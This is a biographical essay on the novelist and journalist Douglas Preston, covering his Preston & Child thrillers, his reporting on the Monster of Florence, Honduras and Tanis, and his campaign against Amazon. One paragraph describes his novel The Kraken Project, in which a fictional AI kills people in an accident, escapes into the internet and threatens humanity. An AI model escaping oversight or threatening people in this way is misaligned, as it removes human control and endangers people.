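# Douglas Preston: museum writer, novelist and advocate for authors' rights

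## From the natural history museum to the Pendergast novels (1978–2026)

Douglas Preston, born in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1956, is an American novelist and journalist. Most of his readers discover him through the thrillers he writes with Lincoln Child, especially their long series about the FBI agent Aloysius Pendergast. He also reports on archaeology, fossils and crime, in magazines such as *The New Yorker* and in books such as *The Monster of Florence* (2008) and *The Lost City of the Monkey God* (2017). For more than a decade he has fought large technology companies over the treatment of writers. From 2019 to 2023 he was president of the Authors Guild, the oldest and largest professional organisation of published writers in the United States, which lobbies and sues on their behalf but is not a labour union.

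### The museum and the first book

Preston studied English at Pomona College in California, then worked for the American Museum of Natural History in New York from 1978 to 1985, first writing and editing, later managing the museum's publications. He was also managing editor of the journal *Curator* and wrote a column in the museum's magazine, *Natural History*. He calls the column "pokey" in *Douglas Preston & Lincoln Child* (2011), a pair of guest posts he and Lincoln Child wrote for a mystery readers' blog. Child, then an editor at St. Martin's Press, had been reading the column and telephoned to ask whether Preston would write a history of the museum.

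Child liked horror, and had discovered H. P. Lovecraft at fourteen, according to Publishers Weekly's *Preston Digitation*. He was an editorial assistant at St. Martin's in 1979 and became a full editor in 1984. While there, he compiled collections of ghost stories and founded the mass-market horror division.

*Dinosaurs in the Attic*, the book that came out of the phone call, was published in 1986, though some reference works give 1985 or 1993. Kirkus Reviews (1986) gave the publication date as 18 November in a notice printed the month before, and Wellcome Collection's library record, *Dinosaurs in the attic*, also dates the St. Martin's first edition to 1986. The Publishers Weekly profile gives 1993, the year of a paperback reissue that Open Library's *Dinosaurs in the Attic* (2008) lists separately. Pickrell's encyclopaedia article, *Douglas Preston and Lincoln Child* (2024), gives 1985,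 which is presumably a mistake, since none of these listings includes an edition from that year.

The book combines a history of the museum with a tour of its collection. The museum then filled 23 interconnected buildings with well over a thousand rooms, and the public saw no more than two per cent of the collection. Preston explored the rest, including the vaults and labs, the 5.5 million wasps and P. T. Barnum's elephant Jumbo. He also told how Boss Tweed, the politician who came to power in New York in 1870, found no way to defraud the city over a planned museum in Central Park and sent men to plough under the foundations and smash the dinosaurs with sledgehammers.

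### A night tour and a monster

Preston and Child give slightly different accounts of what happened next. In Preston's, he showed Child, his editor, around the museum late at night because he was afraid of getting caught behind the scenes with an unauthorised visitor. They saw the dinosaur bone store, 30,000 rats in jars of alcohol, the whale eyeballs, and a mastodon's stomach with its last meal still inside. At about two in the morning they reached the Hall of Late Dinosaurs, where only the emergency lights were on, and Child said, "Doug, this is the scariest damn building in the world." He then proposed that they set a thriller there.

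Child doesn't mention a tour in his account. He says that a few months after *Dinosaurs in the Attic* came out, Preston sent him the opening chapters of a murder mystery set in the museum. Child, an editor, called back to say that good mysteries are hard to write and that few sell as well as Agatha Christie's. He suggested that they write a thriller together instead, set in a fictitious museum.

Both versions can be true if the tour came first and the chapters later. That order also fits the dates better than Preston's own, which puts the tour after publication, at the very end of 1986 or later. By then he had left the museum, and he moved away from New York that same year. An author biography reposted on Margins places the tour during his time on the staff, when he would still have had access to the storerooms. On the main point the two men agree: the thriller was Child's idea. (Publishers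 Weekly's *Child is Father to the Monster* (2012) credits Preston with suggesting that they join forces, but neither man's own account supports this.)

Child recalls that he and Preston began the book "as a lark" and that it progressed slowly, in fits. Preston had gone to New Mexico in 1986 to write full time. He wanted to understand the first moment of contact between Europeans and Native Americans, so he rode a thousand miles on horseback along the route of Francisco Vásquez de Coronado, the Spaniard who led a violent and fruitless expedition across the Southwest in the 1540s in search of the legendary Seven Cities of Gold. Preston wrote about the ride in *Cities of Gold* (1992), and later made other long rides and wrote other books about the region. He also drew on the region for his fiction. In *Thunderhead* (1999), which he wrote with Child, an archaeologist named Nora Kelly searches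 for the origins of the Anasazi, partly along trails that, as Pickrell points out, Preston had followed himself.

Five or six publishers rejected the museum thriller before Tor published it in 1995 as *Relic*. In the novel, an Amazon expedition ships crates to New York packed with the fibres of a rare plant. A creature that needs the plant to live follows the crates into the museum's subbasement and survives there unnoticed for years. When the staff lock the crates in a vault, it begins killing people for a similar substance in the human brain. The directors are about to open a lavish exhibition called "Superstition" and want to please rich benefactors, so they try to keep the murders quiet and hold the gala anyway.

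The monster is invented, but almost everything around it comes from Preston's old workplace. Pickrell calls the museum the major character and points to its labyrinth of passages, the money worries behind the big exhibition, and the scientists' petty competition for grants. A review reproduced on Apple Books praised the "close-up view of museum life and politics". Bill Smithback, one of the main characters, is a journalist writing a book for the museum while its head of public relations edits out whatever might embarrass the directors. He seems to be a joke about Preston's former job.

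Paramount offered the New York museum a seven-figure sum for permission to film there, but its administrators refused, partly because of how the novel portrayed them and partly because they feared a monster film would scare children away. The Field Museum in Chicago loved the premise, so the story moved to Chicago. *The Relic*, directed by Peter Hyams and starring Penelope Ann Miller and Tom Sizemore, opened in January 1997. The screenwriters cut Pendergast and merged his role with that of a police lieutenant, Vincent D'Agosta. The film was number one in its opening weekend but took in only about $48 million worldwide against a budget of $40–60 million. Bookreporter's *Douglas Preston*, a promotional biography, still calls it a number-one hit.

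### How two people write one novel

The fullest description of the method is Child's *How Two Writers Can Produce a Novel Together*, written shortly after *Crimson Shore* (2015) came out. At first, Child wrote the chapter outlines, Preston turned most of them into first drafts, and Child rewrote the drafts. This split reflected their experience, since Preston had written professionally, though only nonfiction, and Child had spent years telling authors how to fix their plots. Child had written stories as a boy but lost interest once he became an editor. Watching Preston turn his outlines into chapters revived that interest. Preston, according to Child, learned from the rewrites to streamline his prose. Over several books, each picked up the other's skill, and Child did more of the drafting and Preston more of the revising.

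So they changed the system. They would outline the next ten or twelve chapters, send the outline back and forth until both were happy with it, and then each claim a group of related chapters. They never simply alternate chapters, which Child thinks would be "a recipe for disaster". Child says Preston is "a whiz at writing action sequences" and can write about almost any place on earth. Child prefers description and conversation, and as a former programmer he often takes the technical material. One of them might write a long chase and the other everything from the villain's point of view. In Preston and Child's *He Said, He Said*, Preston gives the example of writing a run of chapters about Corrie Swanson, a young protégée of Pendergast's, while Child writes about the serial killer, which Preston says he is good at.

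By 2015 Preston and Child had a third arrangement, in which one partner "champions" a book. He writes most of it and leads its development while the other advises and revises. Child championed *Blue Labyrinth* and, at almost the same time, Preston championed *The Lost Island*. Preston's book lost its pre-orders in Amazon's 2014 dispute with Hachette, whose imprint Grand Central publishes the pair's novels. Pickrell writes that the two have followed their original sequence of outline, draft and rewrite ever since they started, but Child's account of the change is the better guide because he was there and names the books.

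While reading about potter's fields, the burial grounds of the poor, Preston learned about Hart Island in Long Island Sound, where New York City has put almost a million bodies in mass graves since the Civil War. He called Child at once, and half an hour later they had the outline of *Gideon's Sword* (2011), the first in a series about a shady character named Gideon Crew. Preston and his wife Christine, a photographer, then rented a boat to photograph the island for the book and landed without permission. Somebody caught them, but Christine had already taken some good pictures.

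The collaboration works only if both men accept harsh criticism and editing. When Child calls something of Preston's "pure crap", Preston first denounces Child's taste, judgment and literacy, but he says, "I have to believe him". Preston in turn cuts many of Child's adverbs and adjectives. Their styles blended over time until, Child says, an outsider could hardly tell who had written which paragraph. Preston recalls in Writer's Digest's *The Power of Pairs Roundtable* that their first British publisher thought nobody in Britain would buy a novel by two people, so it sold the books as the work of one "Lincoln Preston".

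### Pendergast takes over

Preston and Child created Pendergast to fix a problem in *Relic*. Early in the writing, Preston told Publishers Weekly in 2012, Child complained that they had "two New York City cops who were exactly the same" and asked for somebody completely different, a fish out of water. Preston estimates in Colucci's interview, *The Kraken Project by Douglas Preston*, that they came up with Pendergast within a quarter of an hour. He is a courtly Southerner from New Orleans, tall, very thin and very pale, with whitish hair and a black suit, and he seems to have read everything. Pickrell rightly calls his role in *Relic* small, since he shares the investigation with D'Agosta, Smithback and a graduate student named Margo Green, though he fires the shot that kills the monster.

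Neither author expected to build a series on Pendergast. They brought him back for a sequel, *Reliquary* (1997), then spent five years on books without him: *Riptide*, *Thunderhead* and *The Ice Limit*. *The Cabinet of Curiosities* (2002) made him the lead. Workers on a Manhattan building site break into a tunnel that holds the remains of 36 young people, more than a century old, each with part of the spine missing. Pendergast persuades Nora Kelly, the archaeologist from *Thunderhead*, who now works at the museum, to examine the site before the developer can clear it. The museum's archives lead them to Enoch Leng, a nineteenth-century scientist who killed people to find a way to prolong life, and then new bodies begin to appear with the same wounds.

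Late in the story Pendergast reveals that Leng was his great-granduncle. Leng's treatment had worked, and he was still living in a mansion on Riverside Drive when the developer, Anthony Fairhaven, tortured him to death for the secret. Fairhaven then began his own killings. Pendergast burns the last evidence of the formula.

The family connection changes Pendergast's place in the books. In *Relic* he gets involved in other people's trouble, but here he inherits it from his own family. The trouble continues after the case closes, as the mansion becomes his, with a secret basement full of poisons and antique weapons. The authors hint that the house also holds something else, which turns out to be Constance Greene, a woman born in the 1870s whom Leng's elixir has kept looking nineteen. She becomes one of the principal figures of the series. Three novels (2004–2006) then pit Pendergast against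 his criminal brother Diogenes, and another three (2010–2012) concern a wife he had believed dead. The museum remains part of the story throughout. Pickrell reads the charnel house under the building site, Leng's mansion and the museum as versions of the same place, where the dead are kept and put on show.

The twenty-first Pendergast novel, *The Cabinet of Dr. Leng* (2023), returns to the great-granduncle. *Angel of Vengeance* followed in 2024 and *Pendergast: The Beginning* in 2026. Kelly and Swanson have their own series, which runs from *Old Bones* (2019) to *Badlands* (2025).

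The sales figures all come from people with books or interviews to promote, so they are best treated as rough. Writers on the Beat's *International Bestsellers Preston & Child on VERSES FOR THE DEAD*, a podcast notice for a novel published around the turn of 2019, puts the pair's sales at more than 15 million books in North America. Bookwire's *Relic*, an undated publisher's blurb, reports more than a million for that novel alone. Macmillan's *Douglas Preston* credits him with forty books in all, over thirty of them *New York Times* bestsellers and half a dozen of those at number one. It dates from 2023 or later, since it calls him president emeritus of the Authors Guild. Readers in a National Public Radio poll voted *Relic* and *The Cabinet of Curiosities* onto a list of the hundred greatest thrillers.

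### The novels without Child

Preston published a solo novel, *Jennie* (1994), a few months before *Relic*. It is about a chimpanzee whom a naturalist brings home from Africa and tries to raise as a human child. Disney filmed it as *The Jennie Project*. *The Codex* (2003), a treasure hunt, is much closer to the joint thrillers. According to Pickrell, it could have been one of them, but Child turned the idea down.

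Wyman Ford, the hero of most of Preston's later solo books, first appeared as a minor character in *Tyrannosaur Canyon* (2005), where he is a former CIA agent training to be a monk. Preston told Colucci that Ford kept inserting himself into scenes, "like the guest who won't leave when the dinner party is over", until he had displaced the intended hero. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Preston, Douglas* describes two later Ford novels, *Blasphemy* (2008), in which a supercollider threatens either to swallow the world or to speak to God, and *Impact* (2010), in which there is evidence of alien activity on a moon of Mars. In 2012 Preston said, "Hubris and science are incompatible", and compared his books to the tale of Faust. He blames what goes wrong in such stories on the greed and overconfidence of the people who apply science, not on science itself.

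*The Kraken Project* (2014), the fourth Ford novel, is his version of that story for artificial intelligence. NASA plans to put a probe on a sea on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, which is too far away for anyone on Earth to steer it, so a programmer named Melissa Shepherd writes Dorothy, an AI that can learn and modify itself. During a test in a tank of liquid methane, Dorothy reacts to a perceived threat, causes a fatal accident and escapes into the internet, where it is so horrified by the violence and pornography that it threatens to wipe out humanity. Federal agents want to make it a weapon, and a Wall Street manipulator wants to use it to control the stock market. Kirkus Reviews' *The Kraken Project* describes how Dorothy goes from threat to victim, develops a conscience and ends up sympathetic. The blog post *With great artificial intelligence comes great responsibility in Preston's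 'The Kraken Project'* (2014) adds that the program forgives humans their cruelty because they manage to create any good at all. Preston had spent a few days at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where he learned about a real proposal for a Titan boat and how hard it is to trust AI software with a half-billion-dollar mission. On a panel that Asher-Perrin reported in *Pity Captain Kirk, For He Has No iPhone* (2014), he explained that Dorothy's character came from Alan Turing's suggestion of building a machine that learns and then educating it. Preston wondered what would happen if the education had so far produced only a reckless, know-it-all girl of sixteen. On the same panel he predicted that machines would design better machines before long, and he told Colucci flatly that the book "is not science fiction". Publishers Weekly's *The Kraken Project* (2014) calls Dorothy "preposterous and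 unscientific", though its specific complaints are about the plotting. Preston never explains why Dorothy won't copy itself, and its change of heart happens offstage.

Ten years later, in 2024, Preston published *Extinction* and *Fourteen Days*, a collaborative novel he edited with Margaret Atwood. *Extinction* introduced two Colorado investigators, the state agent Frankie Cash and the county sheriff Jim Colcord, and a band of resurrected Neanderthals. Forge released the sequel, *Paradox*, on 21 April 2026, with Aletheia Preston as co-author. In Bookreporter's summary, a recluse's grisly death in the wilderness leads Cash and Colcord to a fanatical secret society while the Neanderthals are still loose in the mountains.

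## Reporting on murders, ruins and fossils (2000–2023)

Preston continued to work as a journalist while writing novels. He has written for *The New Yorker*, *National Geographic*, *Smithsonian*, *Harper's* and *The Atlantic*, and he likes to be at the site when a discovery is made. In Egypt he was the first person in 3,000 years to enter a burial chamber in the tomb KV5. In 2020 he wrote in *The New Yorker* about human skeletons at a Himalayan lake. DNA evidence had made it harder to explain who the dead were and why they had gone there. *The Lost Tomb* (2023) collects stories of this kind. His investigations of a serial killer, a ruined city and a bed of fossils each started a public argument.

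### The Monster of Florence

In 2000 Preston moved with his family to a fourteenth-century farmhouse outside Florence. He was researching a novel set in Italy and wanted to know what the police do when somebody finds a body, so he went to see Mario Spezi, a crime reporter for the Florentine newspaper *La Nazione*. Spezi mentioned the Monster of Florence, who had committed one of his double murders in the olive grove in front of Preston's farmhouse. Preston had never heard of him, he told Badal (2020) in *Interview with Douglas Preston*, and he suggested to Spezi that they write about the case together.

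Between 1968 and 1985 somebody killed eight pairs of people in the countryside around Florence, most of them young couples in parked cars, and mutilated several of the women. The same .22 Beretta links the crimes. The victims in 1968 were Barbara Locci and her lover, and Locci's Sardinian husband, Stefano Mele, confessed and went to prison. He was still there when the gun was used to kill again in 1974, so somebody else must have had it. In 1982 investigators connected the 1968 murders to the later ones and followed the "Sardinian trail", investigating Mele's relatives and Locci's other lovers, including two brothers named Vinci. The murders continued while some of these men were in custody, and in 1989 the magistrate had to clear them all.

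Prosecutors then turned to Pietro Pacciani, a farm worker with a previous conviction for murder. A court convicted him in 1994, an appeal court acquitted him in 1996, and he died in 1998 before a retrial. Two of his friends, Mario Vanni and Giancarlo Lotti, received final convictions in 2000 for taking part in four of the double murders.

In 2001 the investigation changed direction again, when police in Florence and the Perugia prosecutor Giuliano Mignini suspected that a satanic sect was responsible for the murders and used the body parts as offerings. Mignini was looking into the death of Francesco Narducci, a doctor found dead in Lake Trasimeno a month after the last murders. He believed that conspirators had put another man's body in the lake to hide how Narducci died. When he had the grave opened in 2002, the body in it was Narducci's, and Mignini concluded that somebody had swapped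 the bodies twice.

Spezi and Preston thought this was nonsense. They went back to the Sardinian trail and concluded that a younger man from that circle, whom they interviewed at his home, had acted alone. No court has tried him for the murders. Spezi had attacked the official theory on national television in May 2002. In November 2004, police searched Spezi's home and took a computer containing a draft of the book.

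In February 2006, two officers handed Preston a summons, and Mignini questioned him the next day for two and a half hours, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Crime journalist's imprisonment raises alarm* (2006), a letter to Italy's prime minister. The police had tapped Spezi's telephone, and he and Preston had discussed a villa. The two men said an ex-convict had told them that evidence was hidden there, but Mignini thought they meant to plant it. He played Preston a recording, asked for its "real" meaning and pressed him to confess. Preston refused, and he went home after Mignini, by his account, warned that he would be prosecuted for perjury if he stayed in Italy.

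Preston himself gave that account within two months. In 2020 he told Badal a more dramatic version, in which the police telephoned, came to detain him and accused him of being an accessory to murder. The earlier account is more reliable about how he came to be in Mignini's office, though he described the questioning as hostile in both.

Police arrested Spezi on 7 April 2006, twelve days before the Italian edition, *Dolci colline di sangue*, came out. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press in 2006* (2007) reports that he was under investigation for defaming prosecutors, planning to plant evidence and involvement in the doctor's death. An admiring review in The Independent goes further than the committee's list, saying Mignini claimed that Spezi himself was the Monster. Spezi's lawyer said that a judge let Mignini keep him from seeing his client for five days. Three appeal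 judges voided the detention order on 29 April, after 22 days, according to the committee.

Preston told the story in *The Atlantic* that summer and, with Spezi, in *The Monster of Florence* two years later. He still called Mignini "the corrupt prosecutor" in 2020. A Florence court convicted Mignini of abuse of office in 2010, partly over wiretaps on journalists and police officers, but an appeal court annulled the verdict because some of the Florentine prosecutors were also the injured parties. The remaining charges expired in Turin in 2016, and a disciplinary court cleared him of wrongdoing the following year. Spezi's release supports Preston's complaint much better than the accusation of corruption does.

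Nobody has yet proved or disproved the authors' theory of the murders. In July 2025 a DNA test showed that Locci's son, who had been asleep in the car when she died, was the child of Giovanni Vinci, a brother of the two suspects. This revived interest in the Sardinian families but didn't show who fired the gun. On 19 November 2026, Sky TG24's *Mostro Firenze, ripartono le indagini* reported that prosecutors were asking the victims' relatives for DNA. This would help the geneticist Ugo Ricci recognise the victims' own traces on the old exhibits, so that he can look for a stranger's and compare them with those of suspects, including Pacciani. A lawyer for the French victims' families doubts the plan will work, since many relatives are dead or hard to trace. He also complained that a month earlier the authorities had refused his request to test the remains of a woman killed in 1974, saying the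 test would be essentially useless.

Vanni's family wants his conviction reopened. Their lawyers say they have two new eyewitnesses and believe there was a single killer, according to Firenze Post's *Mostro di Firenze* (2026). They agree with Preston and Spezi about the single killer, but the convictions still stand.

The Netflix series *The Monster of Florence*, released in October 2025, is not an adaptation of Preston and Spezi's *The Monster of Florence* (2008), although Hachette now advertises the book as "the true story that inspired the hit Netflix series". Mallikarjuna (2025), writing on Netflix's own site, says the series is not based on the book, and Netflix describes its source as legal proceedings and investigations. The series is easy to mistake for an adaptation because it has the book's English title and follows the Sardinian trail, which Preston and Spezi also favoured. Netflix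 (2026) has since announced three more episodes, about Pacciani. Film companies did buy the rights to the book, but for separate projects. George Clooney was once going to play Preston, and in 2021 another producer announced a series with Antonio Banderas as Spezi.

### Defending Amanda Knox

In November 2007 Meredith Kercher, a British student, was murdered in Perugia. Mignini led the investigation, and its main suspects were Amanda Knox, Kercher's American flatmate; Raffaele Sollecito, Knox's boyfriend; and Rudy Guede, a local man. Preston believed that Mignini, who had interrogated him, was building another fantastic theory. In April 2009 he said on the CBS programme *48 Hours* that the case against Knox was "based on lies, superstition, and crazy conspiracy theories". After a court convicted Knox that December, he told CNN that Mignini was "a very abusive prosecutor" who was obsessed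 with satanic sex.

Mignini replied that Preston held a grudge and was running a campaign. He told *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had felt under attack since the Narducci investigation, and he said Preston had masterminded the American press coverage. In court he complained of an organised operation to denigrate Italian justice. People who thought Knox guilty also attacked her defenders online, and Preston wrote about them in *Trial by Fury* (2013), a short e-book. A year later he published *The Forgotten Killer* with the former FBI profiler John Douglas.

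Mignini was right that Preston wasn't a neutral observer, but that doesn't strengthen the case against Knox. An appeal court acquitted Knox and Sollecito in 2011, the supreme court ordered a new appeal, and a Florence court convicted them again in 2014. The supreme court acquitted them for good on 27 March 2015 and criticised glaring failures in the investigation. Guede's conviction stood, and in January 2025 the supreme court upheld Knox's separate conviction for falsely accusing a bar owner, Patrick Lumumba.

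Preston had been right about the murder charge, but his explanation for it was too simple. He told Badal that Mignini had claimed a satanic cult was behind both crimes. Mignini denies this, and in 2009 he argued to the jury that Knox's resentment of her flatmate had led to a sexual assault. A different prosecutor, Alessandro Crini, won the second conviction. The supreme court objected to the evidence and how investigators had handled it, and those problems did not depend on Mignini's beliefs about satanic cults.

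### A lost city in Honduras

According to legend, a great abandoned settlement called La Ciudad Blanca, the White City, lies in the rainforest of Mosquitia, in eastern Honduras. In 1940 an American adventurer, Theodore Morde, came back with thousands of artefacts and announced that he had found the "Lost City of the Monkey God". He never revealed where it was. Preston later read the expedition's journals and found that Morde had spent much of the trip looking for gold and had invented the city.

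Steve Elkins, a cinematographer, had been looking for the White City since the 1990s. In 2012 he and the film-maker Bill Benenson paid for a survey by lidar (light detection and ranging). A lidar device in an aircraft fires laser pulses at the forest and times their return. Most pulses bounce off leaves, but a few pass through gaps in the canopy and reach the ground. Because instruments record the aircraft's exact position, each reflection gives the height of one point. Software removes the points that belong to plants, leaving a map of the bare ground on which terraces and rectangular mounds are easy to see.

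Preston was in Honduras with the team and described the search in "The El Dorado Machine", published in *The New Yorker* in May 2013. The lidar map showed what looked like plazas, earthworks and pyramids in one remote valley. Lidar can't show how old a mound is or who built it, so somebody had to go in on foot.

The ground expedition flew in by helicopter in February 2015, with Honduran soldiers, Honduran and American archaeologists, and Preston, this time on assignment for *National Geographic*. They confirmed the plazas and mounds. At the foot of the central earthen pyramid, they found the tops of carved stone objects sticking out of the soil. Excavators recovered more than 500 pieces there in 2016 and 2017. Many seemed to have been broken deliberately, and the archaeologists think people left the objects as an offering when they abandoned the place. The builders were influenced by the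 Maya but were not Maya.

Preston's report appeared online on 2 March 2015 under the headline "Exclusive: Lost City Discovered in Honduran Rain Forest". Within days, archaeologists and other scholars had signed an open letter against it. The signatories included Christopher Begley, who had worked in Mosquitia for years, and Rosemary Joyce, a specialist in Honduras. They objected that researchers had already recorded many large sites in the region, that local people knew the forest and its ruins well, and that talk of a vanished civilisation ignored the indigenous peoples who still live there. They saw the story of outsiders discovering a lost world as a colonial fantasy. A Miskito organisation later objected to the name "Monkey God" as racist.

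Christopher Fisher, the expedition's lead American archaeologist, replied that the team had never claimed to have found the White City. He said that this site was in no archaeological record and that nobody had looted it. Preston's article supports him, explaining that archaeologists no longer believe in a single White City and think that Mosquitia holds many such ruins. In his book, Preston traced some of the hostility to Honduran politics after the 2009 coup.

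The reply answers only one objection well. The valley was new to archaeology, and an intact cache of that size is a major find, whatever the place is called. But the critics objected mainly to how *National Geographic* had presented it, and a careful paragraph doesn't correct the impression given by such a headline. Preston then titled his book *The Lost City of the Monkey God*, a name that Morde had made famous and that Preston himself had shown to rest on a hoax.

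In the valley, Preston and many of the others also caught leishmaniasis, a disease caused by a parasite that sandflies carry. Months after they got home, they developed sores that wouldn't heal. The form they had can spread to the nose and mouth and destroy the tissue there. Preston was treated at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research centre near Washington.

He made the disease part of the book's argument. He thinks European epidemics reached the valley before any Europeans did and helped to empty it, and he warns that tropical diseases like his will spread north as the climate warms. His explanation for the valley fits what epidemics did elsewhere in the Americas, but it remains an inference from the timing.

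### The day the dinosaurs died

The third story came to Preston by email from Robert DePalma, a graduate student in palaeontology. DePalma had been writing to him for years, since reading *Tyrannosaur Canyon*, Preston's novel about a dinosaur killed by the asteroid that ended the Cretaceous period. In 2013 DePalma told him about a site he called Tanis, on a ranch in North Dakota. Others had found the site in 2008 and passed it on to DePalma. Preston visited the dig and kept it secret until *The New Yorker* published "The Day the Dinosaurs Died" in the spring of 2019.

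DePalma believed that Tanis preserved the first hours after the asteroid hit what is now Mexico about 66 million years ago. He argued that shaking from the impact sent water surging up a river, burying fish, trees and other living things in mud while tiny beads of molten glass from the crater rained down. Some of the fish had beads caught in their gills, so they were still breathing when the glass fell. Preston also reported dinosaur bones, feathers and eggs. These mattered because few dinosaur fossils lie close to the boundary layer, and some scientists had taken this scarcity to mean that dinosaurs were already dying out.

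Palaeontologists read all this before they could see the evidence. DePalma and eleven co-authors published their paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* a few days after the article. It was mostly about geology and fish, and the only dinosaur find it described was a piece of hip bone. Critics objected that the most exciting claims had appeared in a magazine without peer review, and that DePalma controlled who could visit the site and study its fossils. They also remembered that he had once included a piece of turtle in his reconstruction of a new dinosaur, a mistake Preston himself had mentioned.

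The claims about the fish at Tanis are better supported than those about the dinosaurs. In 2022 Melanie During, a palaeontologist who had collected fish there, and her colleagues concluded in *Nature* that the fish had died in spring, with glass in their gills. This supports the central claim, although one of her co-authors had also worked on DePalma's first paper. A BBC documentary that year showed a dinosaur leg with skin, which DePalma's team thought might come from an animal killed on the day of the impact. Other palaeontologists wanted to see a published description first. Nearly all the evidence still comes from people who worked at the site with DePalma's agreement.

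DePalma's paper on the season of the impact came out in December 2021, two months before During's. She accused him of inventing data so that he could publish first. He denied it and said that a collaborator, who had since died, had done the chemical analyses. The journal, *Scientific Reports*, added a warning that the data were in question. The University of Manchester, where DePalma had been a doctoral student, investigated and cleared him of fabrication but criticised his research practice. The dispute doesn't invalidate the geological findings of 2019, but it makes it harder to take DePalma's word for finds that others haven't examined, and Preston's readers in 2019 had little else to rely on.

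### Inside the story

In each case Preston depended on one person or team for access, and they had a great deal at stake. Spezi had spent two decades on the Monster and had enemies in the investigation. Elkins had been looking for his city since the 1990s, and DePalma's career depended on Tanis. This weakened Preston's reporting, because he saw the evidence largely as people who were already convinced saw it, and in Florence he became convinced too.

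Taking part in the events he reported on gave Preston material that no other reporter had. He could describe from experience being questioned by Mignini and being treated in hospital for leishmaniasis. It also made him a party to the dispute, most obviously when he went on television to talk about Knox.

Preston sounds most like a novelist when he describes the man he and Spezi suspected. He told Badal that the man "never stopped smiling", even when they accused him, and clearly enjoyed every minute. The scene is the most frightening in the book, but it is very weak evidence, because an innocent man might also smile at an accusation he found absurd. Preston said that nothing since publication had made them doubt their theory. He also said he would never write another true-crime story, because the grief of the victims' parents had shaken him deeply.

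## The Authors United campaign against Amazon (2014–2015)

In 2014 Preston joined a dispute between Amazon, the largest bookseller in the United States, and the publisher Hachette. The companies were negotiating a new contract and disagreed mainly about e-books. Amazon wanted a bigger share of the profits and prices of $9.99 or less, according to Morris (2014), in *Hachette and Amazon end publishing dispute*. To put pressure on Hachette, Amazon stopped taking pre-orders for the publisher's books, cut its usual discounts, and kept fewer copies in stock, so delivery could take weeks. Losing pre-orders is especially bad for a new book, because they count towards the first week's sales and so help it onto the bestseller lists.

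Each company blamed the other. In a letter to authors that Publishers Weekly printed, Amazon vice-president David Naggar wrote that Amazon had approached Hachette in January about a contract that ended in March, and that Hachette had not discussed terms until Amazon began cutting stock and discounts. A Hachette executive answered that in April the company had made its largest offer ever to a retailer, that it had made a higher one in May, and that Amazon had rejected both. That reply doesn't contradict Naggar's claim that Hachette was silent for the first three months of the year.

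Preston had money at stake. Cader (2014) reported in *Open Letter From Authors to Readers About Amazon, Organized by Douglas Preston* that *The Lost Island* was due on 5 August without its pre-orders. *Blue Labyrinth* was due in November, and he had a six-book contract with Hachette. The Guardian's *Bestselling authors take out full-page New York Times ad against Amazon* (2014) repeated *New York Times* figures showing that by August his paperback sales had fallen by 61 per cent and his e-book sales by 62 per cent. Preston said he wasn't campaigning for himself, since he already had an audience. He told Publishers Weekly that the real victims were first-time authors and those with modest sales, some of whom had gone back to waiting tables.

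### From twelve signatures to nine hundred

In June Preston wrote an open letter to readers and began emailing it to other writers. He told Publishers Weekly that he hoped for "12 courageous authors", because several writers, including bestselling ones, had said they feared Amazon would retaliate. On 2 July the letter went viral, and within a day or so about 300 writers had asked to sign, including Stephen King and Nora Roberts. David Maraniss also asked to sign. He was an associate editor of *The Washington Post*, which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned. Preston was on the council of the Authors Guild, but he told the signatories that no organisation, company or publisher was sponsoring the letter.

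Publishers Weekly dates the founding of Authors United to 21 July. The group was separate from the Guild, and its first project was publishing the letter as a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*. Thirteen signatories, including King, John Grisham, James Patterson and Lee Child, offered to help pay for it, according to Publishers Weekly. The Billfold's *The Cost of a Full-Page Ad in The New York Times* (2014) noted that Preston also put in some of his own money. The advertisement cost $104,000 and ran on Sunday 10 August with more than 900 names.

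The letter accused Amazon of boycotting Hachette's authors, slowing their deliveries, refusing to discount many of their books, and suggesting on some of their pages that readers might prefer a book from another publisher. It asked readers to email Bezos and gave his address. Most of the signatories were not Hachette authors, and they said they were writing "without taking sides on the contractual dispute". They wanted Amazon to settle it without hurting authors, who had no part in the negotiations. Pace University has the full text of the letter.

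Many writers refused to sign. Preston said in ILSR's *Coalition of Authors Calls for an Investigation into Amazon’s Monopoly* that some of them, "authors you know and love", were scared of what Amazon could do to their livelihoods. That may well be true of some, but others disagreed with him.

### Amazon's offers to authors

Amazon proposed three ways to protect authors while the talks continued. In May it offered to contribute to a fund that would compensate authors for lost royalties, with Hachette paying a share. In July Naggar suggested giving authors the full price of every Hachette e-book that Amazon sold. Amazon would also restore pre-orders, stock and normal prices. Later that month another Amazon executive, Russ Grandinetti, called Preston and proposed that authors receive their usual royalties while both companies gave their own e-book income to a literacy charity.

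Hachette turned all three down. Preston objected that the second and third would cripple Hachette while costing Amazon very little. TeleRead also quoted him as saying of the second that his publisher had paid him a large advance and that "Morally, I would have to turn over that (Amazon) money to them". Amazon replied that Hachette's French parent company, Lagardère, could easily afford the loss, since Kindle books were only 1 per cent of its sales. It added that Lagardère should stop using its authors as "human shields".

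Preston was right that the sacrifice would have been unequal. Chapman (2014), in *Authors call on readers in Amazon book battle*, reported Amazon's estimate that the dispute affected only about 12 in every 1,000 of its book sales. Hachette would have given up all its e-book income from its most important online customer. But the objection is much weaker against the compensation fund, which would have cost each company only part of the authors' losses. Preston's objection also shows that he was judging the offers partly by their effect on Hachette, although his letter took no side between the companies.

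### The case for cheaper e-books

Just before the advertisement ran, Amazon emailed authors who self-published through Kindle and asked them to write to Hachette's chief executive, Michael Pietsch. Electric Literature's *Amazon Asks the Internet to Spam Hachette* reproduced the message. In the email, Amazon compared e-books to the first cheap paperbacks, which publishers had also feared, and quoted George Orwell as wanting to suppress them. But Orwell had begun that sentence by calling Penguin's paperbacks splendid value for sixpence.

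Amazon made a better argument about prices in the message. It had found that an e-book selling 100,000 copies at $14.99 would sell 174,000 at $9.99. Revenue would rise 16 per cent, from $1,499,000 to about $1,738,000. An author on a fixed percentage would also earn 16 per cent more, while readers paid a third less.

However, that calculation counts only e-books. Some people who buy a cheap e-book would otherwise have bought the hardback, and the publisher and author lose that sale. The Capitol Forum's *Amazon* (2016), a report for subscribers on antitrust risk, cites a Wharton business school study, which concluded that two-thirds of e-book sales replaced physical book sales. So Amazon's figures show that lower prices could increase e-book revenue, but not that authors would earn more overall.

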